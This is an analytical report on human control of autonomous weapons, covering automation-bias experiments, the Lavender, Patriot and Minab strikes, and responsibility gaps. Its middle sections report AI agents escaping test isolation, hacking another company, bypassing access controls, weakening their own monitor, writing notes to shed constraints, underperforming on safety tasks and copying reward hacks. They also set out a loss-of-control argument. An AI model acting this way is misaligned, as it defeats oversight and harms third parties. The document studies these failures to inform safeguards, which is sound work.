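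Diplomats at the UN talks in Geneva have been discussing "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that in January 2026 the chair moved this phrase from the part of the draft about existing law to the part about duties specific to autonomous weapons. Some participants in an online consultation wanted people to always keep judgement and control over a weapon's critical functions. One delegation wanted to prohibit systems that do not allow it.

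The added word "control" matters because it suggests that a person can still change what happens after launch, whereas judgement can end there. But neither phrase sets a minimum for the operator's knowledge or time. There is a case for flexibility, since a ship's gun firing at missiles over open sea needs less supervision than a drone over a town. However, the flexibility also lets a military call almost any arrangement appropriate to its context.

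### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can lead a person to act on bad advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject a machine's advice even when they have good evidence that it is reliable.

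*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment with a military task, which surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and was described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

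Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Their willingness to follow the algorithm first rose with their background in AI, then fell. The estimated probability of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 percent, and dropped to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to overconfidence, since people who know a little about AI may think they understand it but fail to recognise its limits. Switching after AI advice also varied with skill at the task, from 18 percent among people who got every practice round right to over 25 percent among those who got none right.

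These numbers measure reliance more than bias, because switching an answer may correct a mistake. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had little to lose by taking advice.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Across all trials in those rounds, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time and civilians 9.0 percent. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent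 for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores.

Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser, human or machine, had been extensively tested. Civilians in the comparison group barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot prove it. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets volunteered for a few bonus points and took part without the sleep loss or danger of combat. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission.

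Kahn and colleagues found almost no difference in algorithm aversion between cadets and civilians. By their count, cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent. Both figures are probably too high. The number of trials counted roughly matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the count seems to include people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

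Better software does not remove the problem, because operators have little reason to check a machine after a long run of correct answers. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies.

### Too many decisions per person

Even an unbiased reviewer struggles when the detector produces many false alarms. Suppose a drone photographs 1,000 objects, of which 20 are real targets. Its detector finds 95 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other objects. The reviewer then receives 68 flagged objects, of which 49 are false alarms.

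| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Other objects | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 68 flags, or 28 percent, are correct. The detector performs well on each kind of object, but harmless objects outnumber targets 49 to 1, so a small error rate on the harmless objects produces more false alarms than there are targets.

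A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each flag finishes the list in about 23 minutes. In 20 seconds, the reviewer can reject a haystack or an obvious tractor, but can't compare older photographs, call a unit near the site, or find out whether a military-looking truck now belongs to a farmer. The reviewer also can't find the twentieth target, because the detector never flagged it.

If the reviewer rejects 80 percent of the false alarms and keeps 90 percent of the real targets, about 17 real targets and 10 false alarms remain. The review raises the share of correct flags from 28 to 63 percent, but more than a third of the approved strikes would still hit the wrong object. For 95 percent of approvals to be correct, the reviewer would have to reject 48 of the 49 false alarms without losing a single real target. Better software could help about as much as this reviewer does. If the detector flagged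 1 percent of harmless objects instead of 5, 66 percent of its flags would be correct before review.

More reviewers help only if they make different mistakes. If three people each independently rejected 80 percent of 49 false alarms, fewer than one on average would get past all three (49 × 0.2³ ≈ 0.4). If all three relied on the same misleading information, they would reject the same 39 and approve the same 10.

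### Israel's Lavender system

The most serious allegation of hurried review concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that analysed data on people in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published accounts by six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, and that the army knew about 10 percent of its identifications were wrong. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man.

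If those numbers applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it would be wrongly marked, and one officer could approve the list in about 206 hours. Checking that a target is male would catch very few of the errors, because a man whom the software had mistaken for a militant would pass.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers could attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently to check that an attack would comply with international law and the army's own rules.

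Kahn and colleagues cite a later *Washington Post* investigation and say that the reports of reviews lasting only seconds are likely incorrect. They attribute the army's use of Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders accepted. That would make a commander's policy the main problem, rather than a tired officer's automation bias. Humans would not necessarily have more control over each attack, since a commander who accepts a low threshold makes one decision that affects thousands of people. The officers spoke anonymously and the army has not published its review logs, so outsiders cannot establish how carefully anyone checked a typical target.

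### The Patriot shootings and loss of skill

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile that homes in on radars, and killed both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed the pilot. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. The error was more dangerous because units tended to leave the system on its automated settings.

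The Patriot crew could choose not to fire, but the British inquiry into the Tornado found that they had about one minute to decide. The aircraft's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery lacked communications equipment that would have shown it more of the air traffic. The army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the Patriot, but had given them little practice in spotting false alarms.

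The false-alarm problem was also much worse than in the example of the 1,000 objects. A Pentagon advisory panel later put the ratio of friendly aircraft flights to enemy ballistic missiles at about 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, a system that mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile produces four false alarms for every real missile.

Operators who mainly watch a machine may also lose the skill to overrule it. John Hawley, an army psychologist who studied Patriot crews for many years, argued that people are bad at staying alert while a mostly reliable system does the work, and that routine drills do not give them the expertise to recognise an unusual case. In medicine, researchers led by Krzysztof Budzyń reported in 2025 on experienced doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found growths in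 22.4 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent before the clinics introduced the software. The study was observational, so differences between patients may explain part of the decline.

Regular practice without the aid should slow the loss of skill, but it takes up some of the working hours the army bought the software to save.

### Lost links and gradual delegation

A supervisor can no longer stop a robot once the radio link fails. The only human control left is in the instructions the robot was given earlier. These may be to return, wait, crash harmlessly or continue its attack, and they may limit where and for how long it can search.

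The danger grows with the time since a person last saw the target. A drone flying at 25 metres per second covers its last 300 metres in 12 seconds. A child could run into the street in that time, but otherwise the pilot's picture of the scene is still fairly good. If the drone instead searches for half an hour, a vehicle travelling at 40 kilometres per hour can move 20 kilometres, and an empty market may fill with people. An order to continue after jamming leaves people with much more control in the first case than in the second.

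Control can also weaken through a series of small changes, even when the communications link works perfectly. At first, analysts search the whole image and treat the boxes the software draws as hints. Once the boxes prove useful, analysts look only at them. The unit then needs fewer analysts, so those who remain approve targets in batches. To save more time, a commander lets attacks go ahead unless someone objects within 30 seconds. Attacks no longer need a person's approval (the person is now "on the loop" rather than "in the loop"), although nobody ever proposed removing that requirement.

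Each of these changes can look reasonable because it saves time and follows months without a visible accident. Reversing it would require staff who have already left. In its April 2026 targeting doctrine, by contrast, the Pentagon openly foresees a move towards AI that acts while people monitor it. According to Acheson, some participants in Geneva objected to draft wording that would only stop machine learning from "significantly" changing a mission's limits without human intervention. A series of minor changes could comply with that wording and still add up to a different mission.

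### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. It killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story reprinted in The Straits Times. Just Security reported that a preliminary US inquiry found American forces likely responsible and blamed outdated target data. A UN fact-finding mission also concluded that the United States had failed to update its records, according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*.

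The school had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2016 a barrier separated it from the base, and it had its own entrance. An analyst reportedly noticed changes at the site in 2019, but entered them in a system that did not connect to the main targeting database. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which relays Bloomberg's account of the unpublished Pentagon investigation, describes how intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then all failed to correct the old classification. They were reviewing more than 1,000 potential targets in a matter of days.

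The Pentagon's software had warned that some of the Iranian records were out of date. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, CNN reported in July that senior commanders approved strikes anyway, and two of its sources said they did so for "expediency". *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, leaving fixed sites such as the school largely unchecked. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the site.

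Much less is known about AI's role. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), US officials have said that the campaign relied on the Maven targeting software to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. No public evidence shows that either program proposed the school as a target or that an AI system decided to attack it.

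Bloomberg's sources say investigators counted over-reliance on AI among the causes. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence. If so, they made an error of omission, taking the absence of an alert as a sign that the record was sound. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that no evidence shows its software was to blame. In mid-October the Pentagon said its investigation was still ongoing, so the claim about over-reliance depends on anonymous officials.

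### People also make mistakes

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, draws the opposite lesson from Minab. Former officials told him that the base was probably chosen from a target list people had compiled over decades, and that human analysts missed both the changes in the satellite images and public information about the school. Software could have compared the images or searched the internet. This account is compatible with Bloomberg's. People may have made the original error, and their trust in software may have made them less likely to look for it.

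People have also overridden correct information from machines. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. The Navy's own inquiry found that the system had recorded the plane climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. A rule that people must always make the final decision would not have prevented the shooting.

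Whether machines identify targets better than humans depends on the task. In Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites these numbers and quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who says automatic targeting captures under half of targets because most are camouflaged. The Pentagon data are at least two years old, and image recognition has advanced since then. Machines are already clearly better than humans at tracking fast missiles, and they can compare thousands of photographs with older ones without getting tired.

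Software can also search for reasons not to attack. After Minab, Central Command tightened its procedures and began using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Palantir reportedly added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for facts that would rule it out. Automation bias does less damage here, because an analyst who trusts a mistaken objection delays a strike, whereas trusting a mistaken nomination may kill civilians. But the objections only help if commanders act on them, and CNN's sources say commanders set the software's warnings aside before Minab.

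## How a military machine could act against its operators' intent

Even an alert operator can lose control if the machine does something nobody ordered. This has four main causes: the machine meets a situation unlike its training data, its training rewarded the wrong behaviour, an enemy deceives or captures it, or its software pursues an aim nobody gave it. Unfamiliar situations and enemy deception already affect weapons in use, and bad rewards can affect any weapon trained by trial and error. Only a much more capable machine could pursue an aim nobody gave it.

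### Situations unlike the training data

A neural network's output may mean little when the input is unlike anything in its training data. Suppose engineers have trained a classifier on pictures of tanks, trucks and tractors, and a combine harvester under a tarpaulin comes into view. Many classifiers give each class a raw score z, then convert the scores to percentages by dividing each class's e^z by the sum of e^z over all classes. Raw scores of 4 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for tractor become 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7 percent. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 become the same percentages, because only the differences between scores matter. The harvester may look very little like a tank, but if it looks even less like a truck or a tractor, the software can label it a tank with 94 percent confidence.

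War constantly produces scenes that image-recognition software wasn't trained on. In 2024 Russian crews began covering tanks with large metal shells to protect them from drones, and older training pictures contained nothing similar. Even bad weather caused the Pentagon's Maven software to make errors. Engineers can retrain a network on new footage or make the software reject unusual images. But retraining can't start until somebody notices the change, and rejecting an image protects people only if the weapon then doesn't fire.

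Weapons that follow fixed rules have the same weakness. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 identified missiles by general criteria, and the aircraft's flight path happened to fit them.

### Rewards for the wrong behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a program by awarding it points, but the points only approximate what its designers want. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a program that played a boat-racing game and kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race, a behavior researchers call reward hacking.

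One badly chosen number in a weapon's scoring system could make it act against its operators' intent. Suppose an air-defence program is trained to maximize a score. It earns 10 points for each missile it shoots down, loses 5 for each friendly aircraft it shoots down, and gets nothing for holding fire. If the chance that a radar contact is a missile is p, and the contact is otherwise a friendly aircraft, firing earns an average of 10p − 5(1 − p) points, which is positive whenever p is above one third. The program will learn to fire at contacts that are almost twice as likely to be friendly as hostile. To make it hold fire until p reaches 99 percent, the designers would have to raise the penalty to 990 points.

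The best-known military example of reward hacking is hypothetical. In 2023 Tucker Hamilton, a US Air Force colonel, described a simulated drone that killed its operator because the operator kept stopping it from earning points for destroyed targets. He later said he had misspoken and that it was a thought experiment. Few fielded weapons could fail this way, because most fire according to fixed rules or an operator's choice. Engineers have mainly used reinforcement learning, which trains a system with rewards, to teach robots to move.

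### Deception and capture

Armies have long used inflatable tanks to fool human observers. An attacker can also fool a neural network by using a computer to search for a painted pattern that makes the network mislabel whatever carries it. The search works best when the attacker has a copy of the network, which is one reason a captured drone is valuable.

An attacker can also misdirect a machine with false navigation signals. A University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys did this to a small helicopter drone in a 2012 test. Iran said it had captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone this way in 2011, but American officials blamed a malfunction.

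An enemy who captures the server that sends out orders or software updates could redirect a whole fleet of drones, rather than just the one they would gain by fooling a single drone. Language models add another weakness, because they take instructions in ordinary text and may follow text from the wrong source. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. In one case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on another company's system, and a second agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. An enemy who could post messages where military agents read them might give orders the same way.

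### Aims that nobody assigned

AI researchers call a model misaligned when it pursues objectives its developers did not intend. Flawed rewards in training can cause this. A capable model can carry the resulting habits into new situations and plan around obstacles, including its supervisors. Misalignment differs from the unpredictability that de Garis feared in complex artificial brains, because a machine can be unpredictable without having any aim of its own.

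The software on a typical attack drone cannot plan to evade its supervisors. It tracks a patch of pixels and contains no representation of its operator or of being switched off. Frontier AI models represent both and can carry out long plans. Militaries use these models mainly in headquarters, so most of the public evidence on whether they would act against their operators' intent comes from civilian AI agents.

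### OpenAI's misbehaving agents

The most serious case began in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well several models could break into software. The test ran on computers that were supposed to be isolated, but the agents found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to look for answers to the test. Hundreds of agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

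OpenAI partly blamed impossible tasks. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Stuck agents rarely gave up, and earlier training had reinforced increasingly complex cheating. Many agents had already found the correct answer but wrongly believed that the scoring program would require more, so they continued for days without improving their scores.

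OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams noticed the messages in late May, but the leaders who responded to an outage on 5 July did not know how important the messages were. The repairs accidentally wiped the agents' message board, but the agents had built another by 8 July. An alert on 19 July, days after the break-in at Hugging Face, led OpenAI to uncover the activity.

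By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most dated from May or June, and the company often discovered them months later. In one case, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data, after questioning in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. The program that graded the model's work did not consistently flag the behaviour.

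Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, describes a model that left itself notes 27 times during training to disregard its normal constraints, including one to "feel no obligation to be subservient". The Straits Times, in *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, reports that two agents doing routine coding in October weakened the software that monitored them, and that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation.

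California sued OpenAI in November. The state says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, and there is evidence that the problem extends beyond one company:

- In a British government test that began in July, models exceeded the permitted scope 19 times. An OpenAI model was responsible for two of these events and another lab's models for the other 17, according to OpenAI.
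- METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by a group that evaluates AI models, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's own reports.
- Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, present case studies of frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these numbers, because companies choose what to disclose and the tests differ widely. It is also unclear whether newer models behave better. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, according to OpenAI. But when researchers presented tasks as safety research, Astra completed only about 10 percent of the items on a hidden checklist, compared with 16 percent on matched tasks presented as work on AI capabilities, according to thezvi's blog post *GPT-6 Astra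 Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. An OpenAI researcher saw no evidence that this was strategic and suggested that the model treated the tasks as suspicious but avoided refusing openly.

These cases mean very little for a drone that follows a marked truck. They are more relevant to military agents that plan operations, search for targets or attack computer networks, because such agents may use similar models for similar work. An agent ordered to find ten missile launchers in an area with only six might lower its standards until ten objects qualified. Armies could avoid some of OpenAI's mistakes, though. The company ran its models with reduced safeguards, and California alleges in its complaint that poor oversight led to the attack and made it foreseeable.

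### Cheating that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether they copy each other's cheating. Each agent had to write a program and could check it against a set of tests, but one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. One way to cheat was to write code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

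Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model. These results for it come from several experiments:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked "accepted" | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |
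| An unmarked cheat and a teammate's warning | 20% |

The agents seem to have taken the word "accepted" as permission to cheat. When told in one sentence that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw neither that sentence nor any earlier work. But agents also copied a cheat that had been rejected, probably because it showed them how to pass a test that honest code always failed.

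Vaid also planted one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the work of six neighbours. The share of cheaters rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted agent cheated to 30 percent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12 percent. On a second problem, however, none of 3,055 agents in the networks cheated.

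The spread of cheating also depended on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. All the tasks involved programming, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

Agents that plan strikes from a shared log might copy comparable behaviour, but drones that exchange only positions and flight paths have none to copy. If one agent got a warehouse past an automatic legal check by labelling it a barracks, and the log recorded the target as approved, other agents could treat mislabelling as an acceptable method. Vaid did not test anything like this, but an easy precaution would be to record a target as approved only after an independent check that the agents cannot see.

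### Teams that act less safely than one agent

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. Every agent in a team used the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that chose which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

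The agents could not meet both goals. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered only 14 treatments. An agent that stayed within budget would therefore leave at least half the sepsis cases untreated.

Teams gave up more safety than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A small gap on one task does not guarantee a small gap on another.

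Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Team members were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice that it was missing patients, or try to fix the problem after noticing it. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap in the sepsis task, but the link was weaker in the recommender task. Group chats and reviews of each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the whole system and able to change any part of it.

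This finding applies to weapons more directly than Vaid's, because militaries also divide a strike into stages. One program may detect an object, another may compare it with records and a third may choose the weapon. Each can do its own job correctly while none checks the whole result, which the people who reviewed the school in Minab also failed to do. But the study used only Claude models, and none of its tasks involved an enemy.

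### One shared flaw in 10,000 robots

Robots with the same software can fail together without communicating. Suppose an army sends 10,000 robots on a mission and each has a 0.1 percent chance of a dangerous fault. If the faults are independent, about 10 robots fail, and more than 20 fail on only about one mission in 600. The army can plan for that with a few spares and a safe distance between robots and people.

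Now suppose the robots have no individual faults but share one flaw, which some event triggers on 0.1 percent of missions. The average is still 10 failures per mission, but all the robots fail together on those missions and none fail on the others.

| | Independent faults | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per mission | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.2 | 316 |
| Chance that no robot fails | 0.005% | 99.9% |
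| Chance that all 10,000 fail | Practically zero | 0.1% |

When the shared flaw is triggered, it can disable all 10,000 robots or send them after the wrong targets. If each mission has a 0.1 percent chance of triggering the flaw, testing will probably miss it, since the chance of triggering it at least once in 100 trial missions is only 9.5 percent (1 − 0.999^100). Over 1,000 real missions, that chance rises to 63 percent. An enemy who discovers the trigger can also choose when to use it.

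In 2007, a software error caused several American F-22 fighters to lose their navigation systems together when they crossed the International Date Line. The pilots followed their refuelling planes back to Hawaii. Uncrewed aircraft would have needed another way to recover.

An army can reduce the risk of all its robots failing together by using different software in different robots. Suppose each half of a 10,000-robot force has its own flaw, with an independent 0.1 percent chance of making that half fail on a given mission. The average is still 10 failures per mission, but the chance of losing every robot on one mission falls to one in a million. Different programs often share mistakes, however. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs written by different people to the same specification and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than expected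 by chance. Buying every planning agent from the same AI company would bring back much of the shared risk, even if the robots themselves differed.

### From armed robots to lasting loss of control

People can usually recover from a shared fault by repairing the software, even if the damage is terrible. Some researchers fear a loss of control that people cannot reverse. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has asked how people can "retain power forever" over machines far more powerful than themselves, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The argument that soldier robots could cause a permanent loss of control has four premises:

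1. The machines are capable enough to outmanoeuvre their supervisors.
2. They hold weapons and control the networks that connect them.
3. Their aims conflict with those of their operators.
4. People cannot stop them.

The robots that carry the weapons usually have the least intelligent software. A small drone can run an image-recognition network, but the largest models need a data centre, and a drone that consults one by radio loses access when an enemy jams the link. These limits are a good reason to doubt that a drone would rebel on its own. They are a much weaker reason to dismiss the risk from a capable AI planner in a headquarters that commands thousands of simple drones, because a simple drone will carry out any properly formatted order, whether a person or a machine sent it. Scout AI's software agents have already commanded several vehicles in a test.

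Armed forces decide which systems a model may use, but in July OpenAI's agents gained access that nobody had given them. A physical barrier is more reliable than a software permission. If a weapon cannot fire until a person turns a key that closes an electrical circuit, no program can fire it alone. The drawback is that the weapon also cannot respond when the person is too slow or too far away, and armies often want autonomy for those situations.

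There is limited evidence of **conflicting aims**. OpenAI's agents mostly broke rules to complete tasks that people had given them, and no public evidence shows that they shared a lasting ambition to take power. The notes about not being subservient come closer to showing such an ambition, but they appeared during the training of an unreleased version. An agent that treats an order to stop as another obstacle to its mission would be dangerous even if it were not hostile.

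Armies have a very strong interest in obedience and would scrap a robot that attacked its own side, but they can only select for the obedience they observe. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* notes that short tests may miss behaviour that appears only in long tasks. A model may also detect that it is being tested, which OpenAI lists as a limitation of its own results. An army that fears a rival's lead may cut testing short.

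The weakest premise today is that people cannot stop the machines. OpenAI stopped its agents in July by ending the tests and locking the main model away. Soldier robots are even easier to stop in the long run because they depend on people for fuel, ammunition and repairs. Even the armed robot that held a Ukrainian position for weeks needed servicing every 48 hours. Today's robots could kill many people after their operators lost control, but most would stop working within days without human help.

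That protection lasts only while people know that something is wrong and are willing to withdraw their help. Secrecy makes them less likely to know. Outside researchers and journalists reported some of the incidents involving OpenAI's agents before the company did, and a classified military programme would have far fewer outsiders watching it. In June, President Trump ordered that military AI systems be controllable, but commanders still have to recognise when to use that control.

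Wider delegation threatens the second condition. Robots already deliver supplies in Ukraine, and if they also learned to load, refuel and repair one another, an army would depend on fewer people who could stop them by refusing to help. That remains a distant prospect, because people would still have to run the mines, factories and power stations. More immediately, an army that has replaced much of its infantry with robots may be unable to switch them off during a war without being defeated, so its commanders might keep using a system they no longer trusted.

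## Who answers for a robot's killings, and who can refuse an order

A court can try a soldier who commits a war crime, and a soldier can refuse a criminal order. An army that replaces soldiers with robots loses both checks unless it finds substitutes.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when no person can fairly be blamed for a wrongful killing. The best-known argument that autonomous weapons create such gaps is in *Killer Robots* (2007), by the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow. He imagined an aircraft, run by a sophisticated AI, that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The AI recognizes the surrender but kills them for a reason of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

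Sparrow first considers the programmers. They are to blame if they were careless, but if they warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the buyer took on that risk. A machine that learns from experience will make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

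The usual answer is that the commander is responsible for a robot's killings. If an artillery shell lands off target, the officer who decided to fire is responsible, and Sparrow accepts the same rule for existing weapons. He rejects it for a machine that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders influence what the machine does but don't determine it, so the officer could go to prison for the machine's decision.

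The last candidate for blame is the machine itself. Blaming a robot makes sense only if punishing it does, and in Sparrow's view punishment has to make the culprit suffer. An army can dismantle a robot, but that would mean little to a victim's family. If engineers ever built a robot that could suffer as people do, it would have the same moral claims as a person, so sending it to die in a soldier's place would no longer spare anyone.

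Sparrow thinks this matters because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death. Without that, an army treats its enemies "like vermin", and their relatives never learn who decided to kill them or why. He accepts that accidents in every war cause deaths for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to a weapon that typically causes such deaths. He compares robots to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to bear the guilt.

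Sparrow's argument covers fewer machines than the paper's title suggests, because it applies only to machines with something like their own reasons for acting. A drone that follows a marked truck has no such reasons, so in his terms it is still artillery.

### An error that nobody could foresee

A robot that kills surrendering soldiers by mistake is a more realistic test. Suppose engineers test an armed robot on thousands of staged surrenders and it passes. In its first winter at the front, four soldiers drop their rifles and raise their arms. Low sun glints off the ice on their sleeves, the software classifies them as men throwing grenades, and the robot shoots them. Nobody intended this or was careless. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023), a survey of the debate, calls such cases hard, unlike the easy cases in which someone programs or sends a weapon to kill civilians and is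 plainly guilty.

The legal doctrine of command responsibility makes officers guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. It does not solve the hard case, because a robot cannot commit a crime in the legal sense and this commander had no reason to expect the error. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* adds that a commander cannot punish a robot. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke proposes sharing responsibility across the whole chain of command, which is sensible when several people each did part of the job badly, but in this example they all did their jobs well.

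The doctrine works much better after the first incident. If the commander keeps sending the robot out in low winter sun without an investigation, the next killing is foreseeable and the commander is reckless. So the gap covers only the first error of each kind, but it is still serious if thousands of robots share the flaw and many make the error before anyone learns of it.

Better records would help hold a commander to account only if the commander did something wrong. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a Pentagon institute in Hawaii, rightly notes that a machine's log can provide the evidence for this, and that soldiers' decisions under stress are opaque too. But here the log would show how sunlight produced the wrong label, and that nobody was at fault. Oimann argues more generally that tracing the cause of a death does not settle who deserves blame for it.

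A state can pay compensation even if no individual is guilty. But the laws of war protect enemies whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise, as surrendering, so killing them through an unforeseeable error may not break any rule. To owe compensation for such an error, the state would have to accept strict liability, paying for harm regardless of fault. Suing the manufacturer is harder still, because American defence contractors are generally immune from claims over weapon design, according to Human Rights Watch. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, the United States disciplined nobody, and eight years later it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability. Payments like this give governments a reason to test their weapons, but the families still don't learn who was responsible, which Sparrow thinks they deserve to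 know.

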